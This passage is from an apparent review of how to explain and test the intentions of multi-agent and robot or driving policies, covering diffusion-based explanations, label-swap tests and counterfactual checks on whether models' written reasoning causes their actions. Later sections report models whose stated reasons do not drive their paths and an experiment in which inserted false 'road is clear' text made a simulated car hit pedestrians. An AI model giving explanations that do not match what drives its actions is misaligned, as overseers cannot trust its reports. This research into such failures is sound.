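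An observer who followed only yellow would see it walk to a switch that doesn't help it get through the wall. The generated state also shows where blue will be at that moment, which makes the cooperation easier to spot. It doesn't show why yellow goes there, though, so a viewer still has to know how the wall works to conclude that yellow is holding it down for blue.

This example is favourable because it has two agents, one successful strategy and a clear sequence of steps. Each agent normally sees only a 5 × 5 area, but Zhang and colleagues also used shared observations and some extra rewards to help the agents learn.

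### Battles with many identical units

The harder tests used battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit. Each state is a list of roughly 50 to 80 numbers. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar each generated state was to the closest real one, and used the weighted index of that real state to judge its importance.

The method did well when two units fought three or three fought five, but worse with eight marines on each side and with five marines against six. Zhang and colleagues suggest that identical agents with similar strategies are easy to confuse. If two marines swap places, the tactical situation is the same, but the list of numbers describing the state changes. The states also contain details that vary a lot but matter little, such as the time until a unit can fire again.

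Results were also weaker in battles where the agents won rarely or inconsistently, including the one with five marines against six. The agents hadn't learned accurate action values in these battles, so the index picked out less useful states for the diffusion model to learn from. The method is therefore least reliable when a team is badly trained, which is when an operator would most want an explanation.

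The similarity score can also be high when the generated state contains errors. It is based on the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. If a real state consisted of 60 ones and the generated state had zeros in six of those places, the cosine would still be about 0.95. A generated state can also score well if it resembles a real state from a different time than the one predicted. It would be useful to compare these scores with those of a method that simply repeats the current state, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a comparison in the main text.

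### Explaining a policy from the outside

The diffusion model in this method is used to explain the policy and doesn't choose any actions, so the agents would play exactly the same without it. Its output is best read as a prediction that the team will soon reach a state like the one it generates, and that this state will matter.

Although the hidden activations come from inside the agents, the model's predictions don't show what causes the agents' behaviour, because the model only has to learn which activations tend to come before which states. If the activations record that yellow is walking towards its switch, that could be enough to predict the next decisive state, even if nothing in the network represents the switch as a goal. The main text reports no experiment that changes the activations to see whether the behaviour changes too, which is a standard causal test. It also reports no user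 study, so we don't know whether these pictures help people understand the agents better.

To adapt the method to a generative policy, engineers would have to learn action values separately, because a policy trained only on recordings has none. They would also have to show more than one possible future. If a pair of drones goes left together half the time and right together the other half, there are two decisive states, and a display that showed only one would be wrong in half the runs.

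There is better evidence that people can use simple charts of a team's tasks. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a chart with a row for each agent, listing its tasks in order and marking those it shares with others. The chart shows only the team's most probable course of action, so for a generative policy it would omit every other mode.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) instead uses a table of which agent does which task, with a list of rules about what must come first. Twenty people tried both this display and a separate graph for each agent. They answered questions about coordination better with the table and rules, probably because they had to work out the connections themselves when using the graphs.

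### Intent as a message to teammates

In other systems, "intent" means information that helps agents coordinate, whether or not a person can read it. In AID, by Lew and colleagues, agents explore an area to measure something unknown, such as pollution, and each can travel only a limited distance. The diffusion model is the policy, and an agent's intent is the bell curve over its planned positions.

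Each time an agent plans, it samples five paths of eight moves. It picks the path that should reduce uncertainty the most and carries out the first two moves before planning again. It also sends its updated bell curve to its teammates. Each agent adds up the curves it receives, rescales the total into a map, and uses this map as an input to its next plan.

Adding the curves together removes the information about which teammate is going where. The agents can coordinate without it, but an operator couldn't recover it from the map.

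Unlike the pictures in *Unveiling Decision Intention*, the map can affect what the team does. If someone moved a peak on the map, the agent that received it might fly somewhere else. The map therefore belongs in a causal explanation of that agent's path, even though it doesn't show a goal.

Lew and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate existing planners. It couldn't fully match them, and they then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning. With three agents, the fine-tuned policy left about 17% less uncertainty than one of those planners. It improved less on a stronger planner that already shared intent in this way, but it planned about four times faster than either. Faster planning helps keep the shared forecasts up to date, since each agent replans after flying only a quarter of its path.

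### An intention that is one number

*MAGIC* (Huk, Hamelijnck and colleagues, 2026) learns coordinated behaviour from recordings in three steps. First, it fits a simple policy to each agent as if that agent were alone. Then it compresses each agent's possible actions into a single number, the agent's intention. Finally, it trains a generative model to sample the intentions of all the agents together.

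The last step uses a copula, which describes mathematically how several quantities depend on each other, separately from how each one varies on its own. For the two arms carrying a pot, a scale from 0 to 1 can represent each arm's sideways movement, with values below 0.5 meaning left and values above 0.5 meaning right. Each arm on its own is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. A copula for a coordinated pair would produce pairs such as (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.6), but never (0.2, 0.8).

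In this example we can read 0.2 as "left" only because there is one direction of movement and we chose the scale ourselves. When one learned value represents many kinds of movement, 0.2 has no obvious meaning and can stand for different actions in different situations. Huk and colleagues tested the method on the movements of players in two football teams, which take 44 numbers to describe. Nobody could tell from a player's intention value whether the player was about to defend or attack.

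The values do help determine what the agents do. They can even be computed before a mission and given to each agent as its own list, so that the agents coordinate without communicating. This resembles assigning roles in advance, except that the roles have no names. An operator with the lists would have a faithful record of something that shaped the team's behaviour but would be unable to interpret it.

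### What samples from a whole team look like

Vatnsdal, Garcia Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi Agent Diffusion Policies for Coverage Control*, apply a diffusion policy to a large team. Thirty-two simulated robots spread out over a square kilometre so that important places have a robot nearby. The cost to minimise is

J = ∫ min_i ‖x_i − v‖² Φ(v) dv

where x_i is the position of robot i, v is a point on the map and Φ(v) is its importance. Only the nearest robot to each point counts, so whether a robot's position is useful depends on where all the others are. A robot that drives away from an important area may be doing the right thing if two others are already there.

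Each robot sees only its own surroundings and receives short numerical summaries from others in range. On maps based on the traffic lights of 50 US cities, the policy reduced the cost to 39% of its starting value on average, compared with 45% for the best earlier learned method and 63% for a standard algorithm. It had the lowest cost in 32 of the 50 cities.

Vatnsdal and colleagues show the variety in the policy by running it 20 times from the same starting positions, for 150 steps each time. They draw each robot's 20 possible paths as a fan on a map, which makes 640 paths for the team. They don't label any of the paths with intentions.

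The fans don't show which paths belong together. Robot 1's path from the seventh run fits with robot 2's path from the same run, but perhaps not with robot 2's path from the eighth. Picking one path from each fan gives 20³², or about 4 × 10⁴¹, possible combinations, of which the policy produced only 20. To label the team's behaviour, one should therefore group the 20 complete runs rather than the 640 separate paths.

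The groups should also ignore differences that don't matter, such as when two identical robots swap destinations, which changes their paths but not the team's coverage. Comparing the areas covered at the end of each run would group such runs together, with a readable label such as "most robots in the north". This would also avoid the confusion between identical marines in StarCraft.

In a live system, every robot runs its own copy of the policy, generates velocities for the robots it has information about, and keeps only its own velocity. Unless the robots share their starting noise, their copies can generate slightly different versions of the team's next move. Each version covers only a single moment, so an operator who wants to know where the team is heading has to simulate many steps.

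*SwarmDiff* (Ding, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by planning for the swarm as a whole. Its diffusion model generates paths for clouds of probability, which describe how densely the robots should fill each part of the map over time. The program then works out a path for each robot from these clouds. In a test with ten real robots, the swarm split to get around obstacles and then merged again.

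A labeller could read "60% pass on the left and 40% on the right" directly from such a plan, before any robot has its own path. The label would describe the route but wouldn't reveal a hidden destination, because the operator supplies the target area as an input.

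## What changes if the policy chooses its intention first?

FOREWARN narrates plans that the policy has already sampled. Alternatively, an upper level can first pick a readable intention, and a lower level can then generate a trajectory to carry it out. For the search drone at the wall, the upper level would output "search site A", and the lower level would take that label as an input when sampling a flight path.

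With s for the situation, ℓ for the label and τ for the trajectory, this is

p(ℓ, τ | s) = p(ℓ | s) · p(τ | ℓ, s)

The first factor is how likely the upper level is to pick each label, and the second is how likely the lower level is to generate each trajectory given that label. Several robot systems work this way. Among those in the survey *Physical AI*, RT-H first produces a phrase such as "move arm forward", and π0.5 first produces a subtask such as "pick up the plate". In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the subtask replaces the user's command as the lower level's input.

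The equation guarantees very little, because it is a rule of probability that holds for any labels and trajectories, including labels attached afterwards. A policy that chooses its intention first computes the label before the trajectory, so an operator can read the label before the drone moves, and an engineer can replace it to see what happens. Unlike FOREWARN's narrations, the label can also affect the sampled trajectory. But the lower level may not use it, in which case p(τ | ℓ, s) = p(τ | s).

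Suppose the upper level picks A and B equally often. If the lower level follows the label, half the flights go to A. If it ignores the label and chooses a site at random, half the flights still go to A, but the labels match the flights only half the time. The problem is harder to detect if both levels independently always choose the warmer room, because the labels then match every flight even though the lower level never uses them.

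### A label for every moment of a drive

Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Meta-Actions for Unified Controllable Trajectory Generation*, apply this idea to driving. A meta-action is a manoeuvre such as keeping to the lane or turning left. Earlier systems assigned one manoeuvre to a stretch of several seconds. If a car finishes a left turn one second into that stretch and then drives straight, the model learns that driving straight is part of "turn left". Zhao and colleagues instead give each time step t its own label c_t, so that every step contributes two factors:

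p(c_t | S, E, C) · p(s_{t+1} | S, E, C, c_t)

Here S is the car's states so far, E its surroundings, C the earlier labels, and s_{t+1} the next state. Multiplying these factors over all the steps gives the probability of the whole labelled trajectory.

The training labels come from fixed rules that a program applies to recorded drives:

- **Stationary:** the average speed is below 0.3 metres per second, or the car hardly moves.
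- **Keep lane:** the path is nearly straight, or the car stays close to the lane's centre or in the same lane.
- **Lane change:** the car moves more than 1.75 metres sideways into another lane, bending first one way and then the other.
- **Turn:** the path bends in one direction only, and the heading changes by at least 15 degrees.
- **U-turn:** the path bends more sharply still, and the heading roughly reverses.

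The rules use a time window on both sides of the labelled moment, so each label depends partly on what the car did next. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) explain in *Instructions Before Actions* that changing a label written after a drive can't change that drive, however well the label predicts it. A model trained on such labels may still learn to follow new ones, but this needs testing.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model without labels to predict a car's next acceleration and rate of turning, then froze it and added two modules. One predicts the next label, and the other turns that label into a list of numbers and adds it to the model's internal representation of the car. At each step, the program samples a label, samples a control command given that label, and computes the car's next position. The lower level is therefore generative, although it samples from a fixed set of commands instead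 of using diffusion.

They tested the model on 661 scenes, and the table compares it with two versions that use long-interval labels. The first percentage is the share of scenes in which every sampled trajectory obeys the label. The second is the share of samples that count as realistic and safe driving.

| Labels | How the model generates the trajectory | Scenes where all samples obey | Realistic, safe samples |
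|---|---|---|---|
| One per long interval | All at once | 64% | 49% |
| One per long interval | Step by step | 73% | 54% |
| One per time step | Step by step | 83% | 61% |

The first measure is strict. In one example, 9 of 10 trajectories generated under "left lane change" changed lanes, but the scene would still count as a failure. However, Zhao and colleagues picked scenes in which the recorded driver performed one of the tested manoeuvres, so the road and traffic may already have favoured the label. On the second measure, about four in ten samples didn't count as reasonable driving, so agreement with a label isn't enough.

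Someone can also insert a label by hand. In one scene, the car kept to its lane when the model picked its own labels, but changed lanes when someone set the first label to "left lane change". The model then switched back to "keep lane" by itself. It can track the manoeuvre because it receives its own earlier labels, which show whether a lane change is just starting or nearly over. Without these earlier labels, the combined score for right lane changes fell by 12.5 points.

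### Drones that receive a skill or a target

In *VolleyBots*, a simulator by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), two teams of three drones play volleyball. The upper level of the hierarchical policy is a set of hand-written rules that assign each teammate a skill (hover, serve, pass, set or attack) whenever a drone hits the ball. A team using this policy won 69.5% of its games against the strongest learned policy without a hierarchy.

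*Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rules with a learned network and expanded the list to seven skills. When a racket hits the ball or the ball crosses the net, the network receives the states of all six drones, assigns the skills, and adds details such as whether to attack left or right. Between decisions, each drone's current skill controls its rotors 50 times a second. Each skill is a separately trained controller, so changing the label from "attack" to "hover" replaces the whole controller. The system won an average of 82.9% of its simulated games against five other methods.

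*AgenticDiffusion*, by Batool, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), begins with a request such as "find the drawer and the blue box". A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, puts the targets in order and decides for each one whether to plan from the drone's camera or an overhead camera. An object detector finds the target in the image, and the centre of its bounding box becomes the goal. A diffusion planner generates a path from the image, the starting point and the goal. At every denoising step, the program resets both endpoints to their correct positions so that the noise can't move the destination. A conventional controller then flies the path and avoids obstacles.

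The diffusion planner receives the label "fly to the drawer" only as a point in an image, so if the detector marks the wrong object, the planner will generate a good path to the wrong place. The label also doesn't specify a route, so the planner may still sample a path on either side of an obstacle.

In 40 real trials in an arena about 3 metres square, the planners always produced a feasible path, but only 32 missions succeeded. Two failed because the drone lost contact with the tracking system, and in the other six the controller got stuck hovering near obstacles. Even a path that completely matches the mission plan may therefore not predict what the drone will do. Processing a request took 20 to 100 seconds in total, depending on the number of targets.

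A system can contain a diffusion model without using it to generate actions. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion to learn what different actions do, then groups similar actions into subtasks. The agents choose the action with the highest estimated value, and the subtasks have no names.

| System | What the upper level picks | Lower level | Is the lower level generative? |
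|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, driving | A manoeuvre for each time step | Samples acceleration and turning | Yes, but not diffusion |
| Xu and colleagues, volleyball | A skill, by hand-written rules | Reinforcement-learning controllers | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, volleyball | A skill, by a learned network | Reinforcement-learning controllers | No |
| Batool and colleagues, indoor flight | An ordered list of targets | Diffusion planner, then a conventional controller | The planner is, the controller isn't |
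| Zhu and colleagues, team games | An unnamed subtask | Picks the highest-valued action | No |

### Swapping the label

Adherence is how often a trajectory generated under a given label carries out that label. The simplest way to measure it is to count successes. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) does this separately for each driving command, which is useful because a good average can hide poor results on rare commands. But counting successes can't reveal that a drone flies to the warmer room regardless of its label.

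The label-swap test can. The experimenter keeps the situation fixed, changes only the label, and checks whether the new trajectory carries out the new label. The new label has to be feasible, or a failure won't show disobedience. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer use two measures:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[M(S_i, ℓ_i) = m(ℓ_i)]

gain = 100 · (accuracy with the label − accuracy without any label)

M(S_i, ℓ_i) is the manoeuvre the model predicts in situation S_i under label ℓ_i, m(ℓ_i) is the manoeuvre the label specifies, and 1[…] is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The test includes only legal manoeuvres that the recorded driver didn't perform. Suppose the search drone flies to B in 30% of its samples without a label and in 75% with the label "search site B". Its accuracy for that label is 75%, but its gain is 45 percentage points. Each label needs many samples, because a different draw of noise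 could also send the drone to B.

The two researchers ran this test on recordings of 321 approaches to real intersections, stopping each recording at set distances from the stop line. One model, Impromptu VLA, had never been trained to use instructions. Its accuracy at 15 metres was still 29%, but its gain was zero.

Qwen-Drive, a driving model trained with flow matching, followed swapped instructions far more often when the label included a discrete command as well as a sentence. With both, it followed 78% of them at 15 metres and 89% at 5 metres, compared with 43% and 34% with the sentence alone.

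Ordinary accuracy can be misleading, as results for another model, Alpamayo 2 Super, show. After further training on drives with a navigation app, it correctly predicted 92% of left turns and 84% of right turns on new drives, yet removing the instructions hardly changed its average error. In the swap test, it followed 55% of instructions at 15 metres from the stop line, 25% at 5 metres and 4% at the line. When the input made the car seem parked at the stop line, the figure rose to 34%. The car's recent motion and camera images evidently kept the model predicting the original driver's manoeuvre, but this test can't separate their effects.

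Robot arms did worse in *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested four policies, including one based on flow matching and one based on diffusion. With the usual instructions, all four succeeded at least 98% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks. When asked for a different object that was visible and within reach, the arms still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, the two policies tested completed the new task in 5.8% and 3.3% of trials.

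A change in behaviour isn't enough to show adherence either. In a similar experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), one policy completed the newly requested task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

### Labels that the lower level ignores

Training data can lead a policy to ignore the label. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, point out that demonstrations in a given scene often cover only a few tasks, so the image alone may be enough to predict the action. They found that π0.5 completed 51.7% of its standard tasks with no instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 tabletop tasks, almost as often as one with instructions (47.8%).

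The label may still be present inside the policy. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two of their policies, and the classifiers identified the newly named object almost perfectly. Finding a label in a policy's activations is therefore weak evidence that the label controls the policy's behaviour.

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy that generates one action with the label and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

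a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Suppose the drone would pass 2 metres to the right of the wall's centre without a label, and the label "pass left" moves it only to 0.5 metres right. Setting ω = 3 triples that shift, so the drone passes at 2 + 3 × (0.5 − 2) = −2.5, or 2.5 metres to the left. On a benchmark of swapped instructions, the best version of this method raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 46.3%. The success rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, so most attempts still failed.

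Training can help too. Training on the extra drives with a navigation app raised Alpamayo 2 Super's gain at 15 metres from 8 to 31 points, though the model still failed to follow many instructions.

A more promising approach is to make the label the lower level's only source for the goal. *AgenticDiffusion* does this by fixing the end of the path, and the volleyball system does it by switching controllers. Neither study reports a label-swap test, but in both designs the label has a direct effect that the lower level can't easily bypass.

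### Labels whose meaning changes

The volleyball system has a different weakness. At first, "set" meant placing the ball for a teammate to attack. Zhang and colleagues trained the skills separately, then trained the upper level with the skills frozen, and finally trained both together. In this last stage, each skill's reward was

r_skill = r_team − c · KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

The team is rewarded for winning and for hitting the ball. The KL term measures how far the skill's action probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version, and c sets how large the penalty is for that change.

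Despite this penalty, the setter learned to send the ball straight over the net. The upper level adapted by assigning "hover" to the drone that would otherwise have attacked. A spectator who read the label "set" would have wrongly expected a pass to the attacker. The label still determined which controller ran, but its ordinary meaning no longer predicted the result.

Freezing the skills would have preserved their meanings, but the jointly trained team won 71.5% of its games against the team with frozen skills. Developers who want the extra performance could repeat the adherence test after each round of training and rename any skill whose behaviour has changed.

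### Why did the upper level pick that label?

Even when the lower level follows the label perfectly, the label explains only the trajectory, not why the upper level chose that label. Sometimes that choice is largely due to chance. In one scene tested by Zhao and colleagues, a car made a U-turn and then changed lanes in one run but kept to its lane in another, because the model had sampled different labels. Their model computes a probability for every label at every step. A display could show these probabilities so that the operator could at least see when the choice was close.

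Hand-written rules are easier to explain. In the volleyball team of Xu and colleagues, an engineer can find the rule that assigned "pass" to a drone, although the choice between attacking left and right is random. The learned system beat this team in 71% of games, but the two systems' skills also differed, so the result doesn't cleanly measure how much readable rules reduce performance.

The reasons a language model gives for a choice may not be what led to it. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, asked Gemini to explain why each step in existing robot recordings was necessary. They then trained an upper-level model to write similar reasons before its commands. That model therefore learned from justifications written after the fact, and only a separate test could show whether its reasons affect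 what it chooses. The driving model in *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) can review and correct its list of manoeuvres before generating a trajectory. This may catch a bad choice, but it doesn't explain why the model made it.

### Does a fixed list of labels make the policy worse?

A short list may leave out the behaviour that a situation needs. For ordinary driving, Zhao and colleagues found that adding labels did not lower the realism score, which was 0.7514 without them and 0.7518 with them. But they acknowledge that a fixed list may be too coarse for complex or ambiguous situations.

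The evidence from robot arms is less favourable to short lists. Chen and colleagues argue that commands such as "put the carrot in the pot" convey too little from the upper level to the lower one. The upper level may identify exactly where to grasp an unfamiliar object, but the commands cannot express it. They expanded a dataset with 38,000 task labels to almost two million commands, including subtasks, simple motions, points in the image and paths for the gripper. With this larger vocabulary, their systems outperformed earlier hierarchical methods on a real robot, and the best type of command depended on the task.

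The extra commands are precise, but many of them don't describe an intention. An operator can easily check a trajectory against "Move from this pixel to that one", but can't learn the movement's purpose from it. A display could show the overall task next to the detailed command. But the lower level receives only the detailed command, so even perfect adherence to it wouldn't show that the movement serves the displayed task.

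## How can one test whether a label names the real cause of the behaviour?

A label such as "heading for site A to check the heat source" can correctly describe and predict every flight of the search drone and still name the wrong cause. If the warm room was always the one with an open door, a drone that flies towards open doors would have made the same flights.

The problem remains when the policy generates the reason itself. Several driving models now produce a sentence such as "slow down because a pedestrian is crossing" and then a path. The sentence and the path can agree even if the sentence has no influence on the path, because the camera image can affect each separately.

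To find the cause, an experimenter has to change one thing, hold everything else fixed and compare the plans. The label-swap test does this for labels that a policy receives as input. If the label is a stated reason for the behaviour, the experimenter can change what the reason cites, edit a goal or plan inside the network, or check whether a much simpler mechanism would behave the same way.

### Changing the reason or the scene

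*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests driving models that take their own written reasoning as input when they generate the path. To test whether the path depends on the reasoning, one can edit the reasoning and keep the situation fixed. To test whether a pedestrian affects the path, one can erase the pedestrian from the images and let the model write its reasoning and plan again.

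Whether a label names the real cause of a behaviour is a separate question from whether the label itself affects the behaviour. A car may brake because of a pedestrian even if its sentence about the pedestrian has no effect on the braking. The sentence is still good enough for an operator who only wants to know why the car braked, but an operator who hopes to correct the car by editing its text needs that text to affect what the car does.

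Editing text needs a control, because a network may react to any change of wording. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

effect = D(a_edited, a_original) − D(a_paraphrased, a_original)

Each a is a path, D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths, and all the paths come from the same random seed. Dividing the effect by how far the path moves when the cameras go blank allows comparison between models. The table shows results for three models on 349 recorded driving events. The second column covers only the scenes in which the model's text stated a move left or right.

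| Model | Path ends on the stated side | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of a decision from another scene | Effect of rewriting the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89% | 26% | 4% | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 49% | 7% | 2% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 46% | 0.2% | 14% | 19% |

Of the three models, AutoVLA's text describes its path best, yet deleting the text shifts the path more than changing the decision stated in it. The path seems to depend on some text being there, largely regardless of its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5's path depends more on the content of its text than the other two models' paths do, but the direction stated in the text matches where the car goes no better than chance. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a car that nudges right on a road bending left can still end up further left. But the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were only a centimetre apart.

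### Text that matches the driving but doesn't steer it

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the model ORION in a driving simulator. ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its driving along 74% to 100% of the road, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. An observer would conclude that the car does what it reasoned it should do.

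They then took a text that ORION had once written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. The planned distance over the next three seconds shrank in 82% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. This is not good evidence that the reasoning itself caused the change, because meaningless control texts had similar or larger effects. The same words in random order shortened the plan in 81% of steps, by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it in 90% of steps, by 0.85 metres. Among the texts that Nguyen and colleagues wrote by hand, only an instruction to accelerate made the car brake more than usual.

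Cutting out a model's own text and putting it back unchanged didn't move the path at all, so the insertion procedure wasn't the cause.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained their own driving models on about 50,000 real situations with written reasoning. Their standard model scored 92.6 out of 100 on a planning benchmark with a three-second horizon. Replacing the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene lowered the score to 92.4. A model trained without reasoning or camera images scored 92.9. A model that had both but lacked the text inputs giving the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal scored 54.6.

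They also mirrored the car's recorded sideways motion, so that a car that had been drifting left seemed to have been drifting right. The model still wrote a correct argument for turning left, based on the images, but then planned a right turn. This happened in every case they inspected by hand.

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training. Their result is convincing for these models, but the task required little reasoning, because a car's position three seconds ahead depends mostly on its speed and recent path, and the model received both as numbers.

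### Text that does steer

Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite in Alpamayo-1.5. On an empty road, inserting text about a pedestrian shortened the distance planned over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These differences add up as the vehicle keeps driving. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would have been without the text.

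They then put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text claiming that the road was clear. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. A text that truly explains the driving can therefore cause a crash when it is wrong.

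These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. Alpamayo learned from real video, so Nguyen and colleagues expect vision to influence it less in the simulator, where the images are unfamiliar. When Manalu and colleagues used real recordings, even the strongest edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that wrote its reasoning and then gave a navigation command, such as a direction to take. When they replaced the reasoning with a fixed, mismatched text, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) fell from 72% to 12%. When they kept the model's own text but randomly inverted the direction words, the score fell to 17%.

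On a second task, where the same model had to output a path to a target, the mismatched text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Lin and colleagues take the collapse on the first task as proof that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning. But the command on that task is a direction, and the text has usually just stated one, so the model may only be copying the word. For a drone, this would mean that the written reason controls which destination the drone announces far more than where it flies.

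Correct reasoning text can repair a robot arm's behaviour. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) swapped object names in a policy's instruction, which made the policy fail more often. Replacing its reasoning with what it had written for the correct instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, even though the instruction was still wrong. According to *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), that policy's actions depend on which objects the reasoning names, but not on spatial terms or the order of the steps. An operator could therefore treat "the red cup" in such reasoning as a cause of the robot's actions, but not "to the left of the plate".

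Text may steer behaviour mainly when the other inputs leave the choice open, which would explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In the robot-arm experiments, corrupting the reasoning did the most damage on tasks where only language determined the goal. Alpamayo-1.5 followed false text when that meant driving past a pedestrian at the kerb, but not when it meant driving into a car that filled its view. Song and colleagues' models had almost all the information they needed before the reasoning began.

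Training may matter too. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1, an earlier version, and attribute the difference to the later version's reinforcement learning, which rewarded agreement between text and driving. But they also report that the later version has a stronger language model and more training data.

### Removing the thing the reason mentions

Manalu and colleagues also used an image editor to erase objects that three of the models had cited, such as a truck or a pedestrian, along with their shadows and reflections. The models then generated new reasons, none of which treated the erased object as still present. This is encouraging, but the path didn't always change with the reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's output first described nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the output described nudging left because of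 another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same, so the truck had not caused it.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, turn removal into a definition. An object is active if its absence over the past two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading:

S(G) ≠ S(G without X)

S is the car's state and G is a graph of everything in the scene that could affect it. A dormant object has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. A distractor is visible but irrelevant. For the search drone, the heat source might be active, a half-open door might be dormant, and a poster on the wall might be a distractor.

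Among 13 models, the best answered 70.6% of questions about such causes correctly, and four did worse than chance. The models that answered well weren't better at planning a path for a scene with a described change. Most either overreacted or kept to the path for the original scene. With so few models, the comparison could detect only a fairly strong correlation, and the reference paths are synthetic. Still, a model's correct answer about what would make it brake is poor evidence that it would brake in that situation.

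Research on indoor navigation shows why a failed removal test needs careful interpretation. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied four models that follow instructions such as "go down the hall and stop by the window". They blurred parts of the images or deleted words and measured how much the planned movement changed. Between 48% and 66% of the most influential 1% of pixels lay in regions that people had marked as relevant to the decision. An explanation that listed only sensible landmarks would therefore omit much of what influenced these models' plans.

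Deleting words from the instruction made no difference to the model AwareVLN in 48% of cases, compared with only 3% for NaVILA. However, an input that has little effect on any one decision can still matter over a whole route. When Makowski and colleagues blurred AwareVLN's stored images, its individual decisions changed relatively little. But blurring 90% of those images throughout a run cut its success rate from 58% to 16%, the largest drop among the four models.

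Removing an input can also leave the behaviour unchanged because another input is enough to produce it. If site A is both warm and brightly lit, a drone that responds to either heat or light will still fly there without the heat source. An experimenter who removed only the heat would wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Removing only the light would be just as misleading, so the experimenter has to remove both together as well as each on its own.

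### Can training make the reasons faithful?

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a dataset meant to prevent empty reasons, in which each text names a specific driving decision and includes only the factors that motivated it. In tests by Manalu and colleagues, the model trained on this dataset still went to the side it had stated only 49% of the time.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) starts from a rule-based planner, a conventional program whose constraints, safety checks and scores can all be inspected. The planner's record of its own decision becomes training text, and a driving model learns to produce both the text and the path. The text is faithful to the planner by construction. But the driving model is a different mechanism and could learn to imitate the text and the path separately, so it needs the same tests as any other model.

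Lin and colleagues reverse the order, so their model decides first and explains afterwards. This raised the navigation score from 72.1% to 74.5% and success on a set of robot-arm tasks from 67.1% to 69.2%. The explanation can no longer affect the decision it explains, so editing it is not a useful test. It could still be true, and one would test that by changing the scene.

### Reading a plan inside the network, and editing it

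A policy may have a goal without producing any text that describes it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such a goal in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned by trial and error, without a built-in planner or simulator.

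Their method has three stages:

1. **Read.** For each square, a probe predicts from which direction the agent will next step onto it, or in which direction it will next push a box off it. "Never" is also a possible answer. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the network's activations g at that square and computes a score w_k · g for each answer k.
2. **Watch.** The predictions for all the squares together form a map of arrows, and the experimenters observe how this map develops while the agent computes.
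3. **Edit.** The experimenters add the probe's own direction to the activations, g′ = g + w_k, so that the network represents answer k at that square. They then see what the agent does.

The probes predicted the agent's moves far better than similar probes that received only the board. The arrows joined into routes, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves, the map became more accurate during the extra computation. In some puzzles, the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, detect that it was blocked and replace it.

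The edits were tested on puzzles designed with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Each edit wrote "never" onto squares along the short route and an arrow onto the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent walks | 95% | 90% | 99% |
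| Same, random edit | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Where it pushes a box | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Same, random edit | 32% | 31% | 4% |

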